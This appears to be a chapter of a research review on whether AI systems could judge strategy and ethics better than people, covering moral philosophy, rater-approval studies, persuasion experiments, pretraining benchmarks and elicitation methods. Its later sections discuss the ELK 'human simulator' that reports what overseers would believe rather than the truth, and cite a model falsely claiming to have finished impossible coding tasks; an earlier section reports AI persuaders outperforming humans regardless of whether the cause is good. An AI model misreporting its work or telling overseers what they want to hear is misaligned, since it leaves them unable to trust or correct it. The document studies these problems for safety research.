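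Csaszar and colleagues discuss a deeper objection from scholars of strategy. These scholars argue that the best strategies start from a new theory of where value will come from, before the data that would support it exist. A model that learned from past text could rank familiar kinds of venture well and still miss the one that changes the industry. Csaszar and colleagues accept that Kickstarter may not test this objection.

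One proposal for decisions with slow or rare outcomes is to build "market engines", simulators good enough to train a model in before it faces a real market, as robots are trained in simulated physics. A roboticist can check a simulation by dropping a ball and comparing its fall with the simulated one. Checking a simulated competitor would require data on many real competitors facing the same decision, which strategy lacks.

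### What superhuman ethical judgment could mean

The amount of money a project raises doesn't depend on what the forecaster thinks. Before asking whether a model could judge ethical questions better than any person, we need to know what makes an ethical judgment right, and philosophers disagree about that. A historical example helps show how their views differ. In 1750, many educated Europeans thought slavery was acceptable. Suppose they had had a language model that condemned it.

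If there are moral facts, slavery was wrong in 1750 regardless of opinion, and a model that condemned it then would have been right even if its judges disagreed. Ethics would then be like physics before the aether experiments, except that no experiment will settle the question. Opinion did eventually change, but that isn't a measurement of moral truth, because opinion can also change for the worse.

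On another view, the right answer is the one that people would accept after thinking the matter through. The philosopher John Rawls called the end of this process reflective equilibrium. A person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, and whenever they conflict, revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. A slave owner who believed that people own the fruits of their labour would have had to revise either that principle or his view of slavery. On this view, a superhuman judge reaches the answer before everyone else, so its verdicts resemble forecasts that can be checked only much later.

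Suppose a model had condemned slavery in 1750. If the right verdict is only what people agree on, that model was wrong, and later models that gave the same verdict were right. This conclusion is awkward, and it changes if enslaved people are also polled, so the right verdict depends on who is included. On this view, a model could be extremely good at finding out what people agree on, or at finding terms that opponents would both accept. But it couldn't be better than everyone at ethics, because people's agreement would define the right answer.

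The argument requires that a moral verdict can be right even when nearly everyone rejects it. That is possible if there are moral facts, or if the right verdict is the one people would reach after reflection. If right and wrong depend only on what people currently agree on, step 3 is wrong to list ethics among the domains without a checker, because a well-run survey would be the checker. The reflective view suits the argument better than moral facts do because it gives researchers something to test. An experimenter could ask people to discuss a hard case for several weeks, then check whether a model had predicted their conclusions. This would test only a few weeks of reflection, and the test would be invalid if the model joined the discussion and persuaded people to accept its prediction.

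Even if a model had superhuman ethical judgment, people would struggle to recognize it. They trust a chess program or a surgeon because of a track record, but nobody can compile a track record for a moral adviser without already knowing the right answers. Proposals for "artificial moral experts" assume that moral expertise is possible, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that this assumption still needs examining.

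When no outcome settles the answer, programs tend to learn from human judgment instead, as an early program called MedEthEx did. A medical ethicist judged possible responses to cases by four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. The program then looked for a rule that explained all her verdicts. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, MedEthEx couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it could at most predict what one ethicist would advise. Other ethicists might disagree with her about the case, the principle or the whole framework.

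Philosophers also argue about whether people should defer to moral experts at all. A patient can simply believe a pharmacist who warns that two medicines are dangerous together, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with giving up meat only because an expert has declared it immoral, since the person then acts without understanding the reason. Others reply that people who are likely to be mistaken should take good advice wherever they can get it. The objection to deference is strongest on the reflective view, because an answer that people could never come to accept for their own reasons wouldn't be the right one.

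### What readers' approval measures

Most tests of models' moral advice ask readers what they think of it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered the same questions after seeing one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. Readers who didn't know the sources found the two sets about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. A small panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics preferred it 55.5% of the time, but gave too few answers to rule out chance.

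Meincke and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Dillion and others with a later model, GPT-4o. Readers rated the model's advice above both ordinary people's and Appiah's on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness.

A rating for correctness is still an opinion, and the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues shows how easily such opinions shift. Readers who saw the two replies labeled by source chose GPT-4's 46.8% of the time, while readers who saw them without labels chose it 53.7% of the time, even though the labels can't affect whether the advice is right.

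Writing style may also matter. Meincke and colleagues couldn't separate the quality of GPT-4's advice from how smoothly it was written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. They rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those of university students. A reply to that work, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. A blind panel in 1750 might well have preferred a thoughtful defence of slavery, because removing every effect of labels and style would not remove the readers' shared moral mistakes.

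Some ethical questions do have an answer key. BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025) describes an honesty test for clinicians based on the law, professional guidance, publishing codes and notions such as integrity. *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (Sokol, 2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 43 out of 44, above the average mark. Its only mistake was to miss that a requirement was mandatory. Training on such a key would teach a model the profession's rules very well, but the model would lose marks if it found a fault in them.

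Other mistakes can be found without an answer key. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* covers experiments in which models, unlike people, were biased towards "yes" or "no" when answering moral dilemmas. A model that leans towards "no" might answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when the same person asks whether to stay silent. At least one of those answers is wrong on any theory of ethics. A program could detect this contradiction, as it can detect inconsistent forecasts.

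Changes in a model's moral outlook are harder to score. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more inclined to choose whatever has the best total result. A utilitarian would call that progress, and a defender of individual rights would call it decline. Asking readers which version they prefer wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would only show how many of them are utilitarians.

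### Persuasion can be scored

Researchers can measure whether moral advice changes people's minds, but not whether it is right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The participants then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the argument. A company's strategy has no such comparison, and each conversation takes only about 15 minutes.

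| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| AI systems | about 13 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for online workers | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

The debaters included four world champions. They were paid to research the issues, and for the coached round they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

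In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI systems' advantage came from writing more and writing faster. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. So the AI systems are superhuman at producing arguments quickly, but the experiment gives much less reason to think they have superhuman judgment about which argument to use.

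When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

More importantly for ethics, a persuader scores the same for moving somebody towards a bad policy as towards a good one. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders made more false claims. Readers who rate moral advice just after reading it are also partly rating how convincing it was. Training a moral adviser for approval could therefore make it superhuman at persuasion without improving its ethics.

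### Research that people judge only by argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. He is worried about AI systems that do research on AI safety. In some fields, progress means a number improves, such as a model's score at predicting internet text. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and much of physics, researchers have to interpret their results, but new experiments and mathematics keep correcting them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, people think and argue until they reach a view, and no later result shows whether they were right. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, because disagreements in these fields last so long.

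He doesn't conclude that AI systems will be bad at conceptual research, since leading models already seem to him better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and philosophical work doesn't have to wait for experiments. He worries that people won't be able to tell good work from bad at the level of top experts. He hopes AI systems will first learn to do experimental safety research, then use it to test better ways of evaluating conceptual research. He admits that these tests are hardest to run in fields like philosophy, where researchers have few agreed answers to test against.

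The computer scientist Wei Dai is more pessimistic. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He considers several ways this could happen. People could solve the questions in advance and build the answers into AI systems, or AI systems could learn philosophical reasoning from people. Humanity could stop developing technology for thousands or millions of years while it works on the questions. AI systems could also remain under the control of their users, some of whom care about philosophy. Dai expects each of these to go wrong, given competition and the difficulty of coordinating.

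Another route on his list is what he calls solving metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning, so that an AI system could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. That would give ethics the verifier it lacks. But metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so anyone who proposed a solution would have to persuade people of it without such a verifier.

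Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI systems under human control could help with the philosophy. He suspected that AI might even narrow the gap between technical and philosophical progress, because people are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement, but he called this intuition fragile. Dai answered that the most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning looked riskier than leaving the work to people. He also expected developers to invest more in technical ability because customers pay for it.

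## What pretraining can know that no individual does

Step 6 of the argument leaves pretraining as the only source of superhuman judgment on questions like the ones that worry Dai. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so it isn't obvious how the model could judge better than they do. It could do so in at least three ways: by combining facts that no single person knows all of, by averaging out errors that people make independently, and by learning from records of what actually happened.

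### Combining facts and averaging errors

Suppose one journal reports that a compound thins the blood, and another, with different readers, reports that patients with a rare disease have unusually thick blood. Together the papers suggest a treatment, but nobody who reads only one of them can see it. A model trained on both journals may have learned both facts. It may still fail to connect them, because it can predict each paper without doing so.

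Averaging works without any new connection between facts. Suppose 101 judges each answer yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. The sum is about 98%. This is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when each judge is better than chance. If each judge is right only half the time, the majority is also right only half the time.

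Now suppose that all the judges make the same mistake on a fifth of the questions. Averaging can't correct those answers, so accuracy can't exceed 80%. If each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, each must be right 75% of the time on the remaining questions, and a majority vote of many judges gets nearly all of those right.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Same mistake on a fifth of the questions |
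|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

The group with the shared mistake still does much better than any of its members.

A language model can be used to take something like a majority vote among authors. If 60% of the authors who discuss a question give the right answer and the rest all give the same wrong one, the best predictor of their text gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. Sampling from the model is then right only as often as a random author. But a developer can lower the temperature, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. The model is right 60% of the time at *T* = 1, about 69% at *T* = 0.5, and about 98% at *T* = 0.1.

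In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to predict the moves in chess transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this happen. In the three-move game, a low-temperature imitator would play A every time, so it would do better than an ordinary imitator but never find B. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect with simulated experts who each write about what they know, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources.

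### Results as well as opinions

The third way doesn't depend on most people being right. A report on a drug trial might state that the patients who took the drug recovered faster, or no faster, depending on what happened to them, whatever the researchers expected. At that point in the text, the pretraining loss −log *p* is the logarithmic score, which some developers use to train forecasters. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest probabilities. The text acts as a kind of verifier, because it contains the outcome that the model forecasts when it predicts the next word.

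Michelson and Morley's paper, for example, reported that the effect most physicists expected from the aether had not appeared. A model that predicted the effect would have had a high loss on the sentences reporting its absence.

This verifier has its own bias because journals prefer striking results. A model learns how often papers report an effect, which can be higher than how often the effect is real.

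### BrainBench

In a test called BrainBench, models did better than neuroscientists at predicting the results of neuroscience studies (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*). The test used 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair was published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. The other was a copy in which neuroscientists had changed the results, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases", but left the background and methods alone. The task was to pick the real abstract.

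The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to a model, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over the tokens in the abstract)

The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each item raised the human score to 66.2%.

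Models that had only been through pretraining beat the versions their developers had tuned for conversation by about 3 points, which directly supports step 6. The skill was there before any later training, and tuning seems to have weakened it slightly. Training one model further on 1.3 billion tokens from 100 neuroscience journals added another 3 points. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than twenty years to read that much text.

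The comparison is with individual experts, though, and averaging alone could explain a gap this large. If each expert is right 63.4% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of nine experts would be right 80% of the time, and a vote of eleven 82%. The models therefore did about as well as a panel of roughly ten neuroscientists with independent errors.

There is some evidence that the models did more than reproduce human opinion. The items that were hard for the models were mostly not the ones that were hard for people (the correlation was 0.15), while much the same items were hard for different models (0.75). But each item had only about five human answers, which makes the measure of human difficulty noisy and lowers the first correlation.

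Memorization probably doesn't explain the scores. Models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch, without the test items, also beat the experts. Hindsight is a bigger worry, because scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and the background sentences may hint at it. When the models were given only the sentences with the results, their accuracy fell sharply. They were therefore using the rest of the abstract, but they could have been reasoning from the methods or picking up hints from the framing.

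A follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combines expert and model judgments, and Luo and colleagues report that the combination beats either alone. So the experts knew things that the models either hadn't learned or couldn't use.

### Predicting experiments on people

Social scientists have run similar tests with experiments on attitudes and behaviour. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as that for human forecasters' predictions.

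The published version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary that GPT-4 ranked the treatments well but estimated their effects at about twice their real size. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, adds that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, and that the model was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments. The exaggeration looks like a shared mistake that the model learned from people, or from journals that favour large effects, so averaging would not remove it.

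Models have tended to predict results about as well as pooled experts. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, an earlier model.

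The strictest test of whether models can predict unseen results in economics is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt described each study using the plans economists had registered for it, so the descriptions were less likely to hint at the results. She took 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. Each model was scored only on papers released after its stated knowledge cutoff, and none had web search. A question might ask how much a free-delivery threshold changes the share of visitors who buy something.

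Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.1 means a treatment shifted the average by a tenth of the typical spread between people. This table gives the mean squared error on the 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
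| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Noise in the experiments themselves accounted for nearly 40% of Astra's squared error on the questions where Vivalt could estimate that noise. The models exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had. When Astra forecast a difference of 0.10 between two effects, the real difference averaged about 0.086. When Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

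Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with people, so her findings don't show superhuman judgment. They also don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because all the models had further training afterwards. A model may have had access to some results before predicting them, although she excluded papers with earlier public disclosures and her findings were similar when she dropped the papers the models predicted best.

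### Harder tests in natural science and AI research

Models do much worse on *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a set of 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for a number or a description. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right without web search. Experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%, slightly below the best models.

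The experts knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their self-rated confidence. On BrainBench, however, a model's confidence did track its accuracy. Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the model's probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues used the models' ratings of their own confidence from 1 to 5. The tasks differ too, but some of the gap may arise because self-ratings miss information the models have.

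*SciPredict* also tests whether models combine facts. Experts listed the background facts that mattered for each question, and showing a model this list raised its accuracy by about 3 points on average. Sehwag and colleagues quizzed the models and found that each already knew more than 70% of the listed facts. Yet nearly all the models did worse when the list left out the facts they already knew. Models usually did worse with lists they wrote themselves than with no list. A model can therefore know the relevant facts but not use them until someone who understands the question picks them out.

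In AI research, language models could predict which idea would perform better only after extra training. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and the other leading models of the time did little better, even when they could search earlier papers. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 past pairs, GPT-4.1 with paper search scored 77% on 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's cutoff.

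On a harder set of 45 pairs, the trained system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22. The seven-pair difference is small and could partly be luck. The experts' vote was no better than a coin toss, so combining their judgments gave no useful signal on these questions. The system also got 63.6% right on a set of unpublished projects, so it could not have memorized their results.

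It is unclear whether the 6,000 pairs taught GPT-4.1 to judge ideas or drew out a skill it already had. The same training raised GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Much of the result therefore depended on what the stronger model had already learned. Tuning GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning brought no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of that reasoning. Another possibility is that step-by-step deduction doesn't help with this kind of judgment. Luo and colleagues suspect this may be true of predictions in neuroscience, which they think draw on many weak signals.

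### Whether a text predictor only imitates

A long-standing objection is that a text predictor learns what people would say, including their errors. GPT-4 exaggerates effects, as people do, which fits this objection well.

A corpus contains many authors who describe the same world from different positions. Suppose ten people describe a road accident, and a model has to predict the statement of an eleventh, who stood on the other side of the road. The model will predict her statement better if it works out where the cars were and what she could see than if it averages the other ten. If she is careless, the model also needs to know what kind of mistakes she makes. Training a model to predict many different authors therefore rewards it for representing the events separately from each author's distortions. Training it to predict recorded results does too, because those results don't depend on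 any author's beliefs.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) partly supports the reply. Models trained on scientific text with the order reversed also did very well on BrainBench, so the skill doesn't depend on the order in which people write and read. But the reversed text still contained everything the scientists had reported, so the experiment can't show whether a model separates facts from opinions.

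The reply describes what would help a very good predictor, but a particular model may have learned something cruder. The reply also fails when all the authors make the same mistake. If the same reflection in a shop window fooled every witness, the best reconstruction from their statements will contain the same error. And a model that has worked out what happened may still give the typical witness's account when asked, because that is the most likely text. Getting it to report the better answer is a problem of elicitation.

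The sociologist Josef Brüderl also worries in the taz article that if researchers publish results simulated by a model, those results will enter the data used for later simulations. Text would then be a less reliable verifier, because some of the outcomes recorded in it would be earlier models' guesses.

### Subjects with and without recorded outcomes

Text contains the most outcomes in fields that routinely publish them. Medicine has trial results. Weather services, stock exchanges and sports leagues keep long records. Engineers write reports on why bridges and aircraft failed, and programmers discuss which fixes worked. Training on this text repeatedly corrects a model against what happened, even if most of the commentary is wrong.

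Long-range strategy leaves a much poorer record. Companies keep most of their plans secret, and often nobody writes about the ventures that fail. People usually explain a success after it has happened, which makes a lucky plan look sound. Plans that run over decades, such as a country's industrial policy, also have few comparable cases to learn from.

Text can't record the outcome of a moral question, because no later event settles it. For a model trained on the writing of 1750, the correct next word in a sentence about slavery reflects whatever the author believed. Averaging many authors' views would not have helped much, because published writers shared many assumptions and few enslaved people could publish.

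Pretraining could still help in ethics in narrower ways. A model can learn the consequences of actions from text, such as how patients fare when doctors hide a diagnosis. Those consequences are a large part of ethics for a utilitarian, but knowing them would help much less if lying is wrong regardless of what follows. A model might also combine a principle that most people in 1750 accepted, such as that workers own what they produce, with accounts of plantations that most of those people had never read. Text such as letters and memoirs also records people changing their minds. If the right answer is the one people would reach after reflection, those changes are a kind of outcome, though an unreliable one.

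Even predicting what people will do seems harder in this area than elsewhere. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature, some of which the model may have seen in training. The paper found that experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were the hardest to predict.

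## Drawing out judgment that nobody can check

Suppose pretraining has given a model better judgment about some strategic or moral questions than any person has. According to step 7 of the argument, the hard part would then be getting the model to report that judgment. Researchers study this problem on questions whose answers they know. They withhold the answers during training, then use them to measure how much of the model's ability the training drew out.

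A model's answers may not reflect everything it has learned, either because it fails to use that knowledge, as many models did on *SciPredict*, or because it learned in training to give the answer people would give.

### The diamond and the hacked camera

The best-known statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would let a thief hack the cameras and take the diamond while the video still shows it in place. The system may know this, because predicting the video well requires working out what happens in the room. "Latent knowledge" is what the system knows but people can't see on the video.

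An obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for scenarios simple enough for them to understand, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. At least two very different reporters would match them perfectly. The "direct translator" translates the system's internal picture of what is happening into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as translating only the observations, then filling in the rest by reasoning as a person would.

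The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever the person watching would be right. If a thief has hacked the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. The developer therefore can't tell from good answers on the training scenarios which reporter the training has produced.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenarios and get 20 wrong. The direct translator matches 980 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Collecting more labels from the same people would make training favour it more strongly.

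Models already make false claims that people would like to hear. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed in 29% of attempts to have finished. People can catch this by running the code, but they would have no such check on a model's advice about entering a market.

One response is to install more cameras and watch them more carefully. ARC considers this sensible but insufficient, because it may fail against a system that carries out sophisticated plans. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, from a contest that ARC held for solutions. It would reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look identical on video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A human simulator sees only the video, so it gives the same answers in both. But this reward doesn't specify which hidden facts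 the answers should depend on. A reporter could keep simulating a person and vary its answers with some hidden detail that nobody cares about.

ARC looks for a training method that would work even in the worst case. Other researchers have instead asked how often real models behave like the translator when their supervisors make mistakes.

### Small models as stand-ins for people

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and others at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their pretrained models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. First they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct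 labels and used its accuracy, which they called the ceiling, as an estimate of the best the large model could do on the task.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that training on weak labels closes:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 78%, and the ceiling, which is what the student would reach if trained on correct labels, is 90%, then the student has recovered (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A student that copies its supervisor exactly scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

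| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions from 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the typical figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Finding the best first move in a chess puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the student was only a little stronger | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
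| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Pretraining further on the replies themselves, which added 10 to 20 points |

The student beat its supervisor in almost every setting, even though it was trained only to copy the supervisor's labels. One explanation is that a large model already has the idea behind most of the labels, while a small model's mistakes follow no pattern that the large model can easily learn. Consistent with this, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did.

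With enough training, though, a student learns its supervisor's mistakes. On the chatbot task, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more points of the gap than training to the end. But the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

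The confidence loss partly rewards the student for keeping its own answer. Suppose the student gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and the supervisor's label gives it 60%. Plain training pulls the student towards 60%, which would change its answer from false to true. In a simplified version of the new method, half of the training signal comes from the supervisor's label and half from the student's current answer, "false", which counts as 0%. This pulls the student towards 30%, so it still answers "false".

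This works when the student's answers are better than its supervisor's. When the two were close in ability, the confidence loss slightly reduced accuracy because it also reinforces the student's mistakes.

The result for chatbot replies matters most for advice about strategy or ethics, where a judge has to compare whole answers. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike, who worked on the project, took it as some evidence that training on human ratings will draw out far less than stronger models can do. He also said that this is only an argument by analogy, because people differ from small models and can currently judge most chatbot replies well. The correct labels in this task were also human preferences, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would only have become better at predicting what people like.

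*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out two other ways in which the experiments may be too optimistic. Large models learn from human text, so they are very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but they have not been trained in the same way to predict a small model's mistakes. It may therefore be much easier for a strong model to learn to simulate a human than to simulate a small model.

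The other problem is that the answers to many test questions, or to similar ones, probably appeared in the pretraining text. Judgment better than any person's wouldn't be written down anywhere, so it may be harder to elicit. A side experiment is somewhat reassuring. The team used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a much better vision model whose pretraining had included images but no category labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet. But the categories were ordinary ones that people had defined, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can draw out ideas that people lack.

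### A measure that needs a known ceiling

The performance gap recovered depends heavily on the ceiling. Suppose researchers somehow know that the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student 78%, but can't measure the ceiling. The student has recovered 90% of the gap if the ceiling is 80%, but only 47% if it is 98%, which would leave more than half of the possible improvement still to draw out.

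Researchers can't measure the other two numbers on questions of strategy or ethics either, because all three require an answer key. Burns and his coauthors acknowledge that they won't have a key for tasks that people can't evaluate, and they use one only for research. They used the answer key many times while choosing their methods, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

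Even a known ceiling doesn't exactly measure what the model knows. Training on thousands of correct answers may teach the model new things, which would make the ceiling too high. It may also fail to draw out everything the model already knows, which would make the ceiling too low. One result suggests that on the language tasks, the labels mostly clarified what the model was supposed to do. On many of those tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt, too few to teach much, as after full training.

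### Labels that predict one another

If human labels pull a model towards human mistakes, a developer could try using no labels at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by a team mostly at Anthropic, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization, in which the model labels its own training examples. The method searches for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

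The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The weight α, usually 50 at the start, sets how much this predictability counts relative to contradictions.

For example, a model might have to label four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the same two claims about writing correct code and cheating on its tests. It can choose honesty and correct code as the more harmless options without contradiction, or honesty and cheating. But the first set of labels is easier to predict, because somebody who sees that honesty won the first comparison would expect correct code to win the other. If the model gives each label in that set a probability of 0.9, the score is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21, compared with about −139 if it gives each label in the mixed set a probability of 0.5.

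Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Choose about eight examples and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading all the other labelled examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keep the one with the best score.
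4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search recover from a bad start. With the team's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 61% chance of being kept in the first iteration, but only about 2% in the thousandth. When the search ends, the developer trains the model on the resulting labels.

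The four claims also show a weakness. If every label is reversed, so that lying and cheating count as harmless, the labels still don't contradict one another and still predict one another. The sensible set scores higher only because the model already understands the word "harmless". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to rely on that understanding. Choosing the most coherent labels means choosing those the pretrained model can describe most briefly, and a pretrained model is the best available guide because it has learned from the largest sample of data. But that sample is mostly human writing, so a widespread mistake in it can also make false labels look coherent.

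### What the method achieved and where it failed

The team tested the method with Llama models on three standard tasks. The first was to spot wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The second, TruthfulQA, uses questions on subjects about which people commonly hold false beliefs. The third, Alpaca, was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. Asking the pretrained model directly was often no better than guessing. The table shows accuracy after training on three kinds of labels, and includes a fourth task described below.

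| Task | Labels from outside | Labels written by GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 78.1% (correct answers) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (correct answers) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's choices) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing a writer's gender | 80.5% (correct answers) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

This is good evidence for part of step 7. On these tasks the models had far more ability than their first answers showed, and the method drew out nearly as much of it as training on correct answers did. The results in the GPT-4o column also fit the idea that human feedback limits how much of its ability a model shows. On Alpaca, labels from this heavily trained commercial model were no better than one person's choices, and the team suggests that the human data in its training may have limited it.

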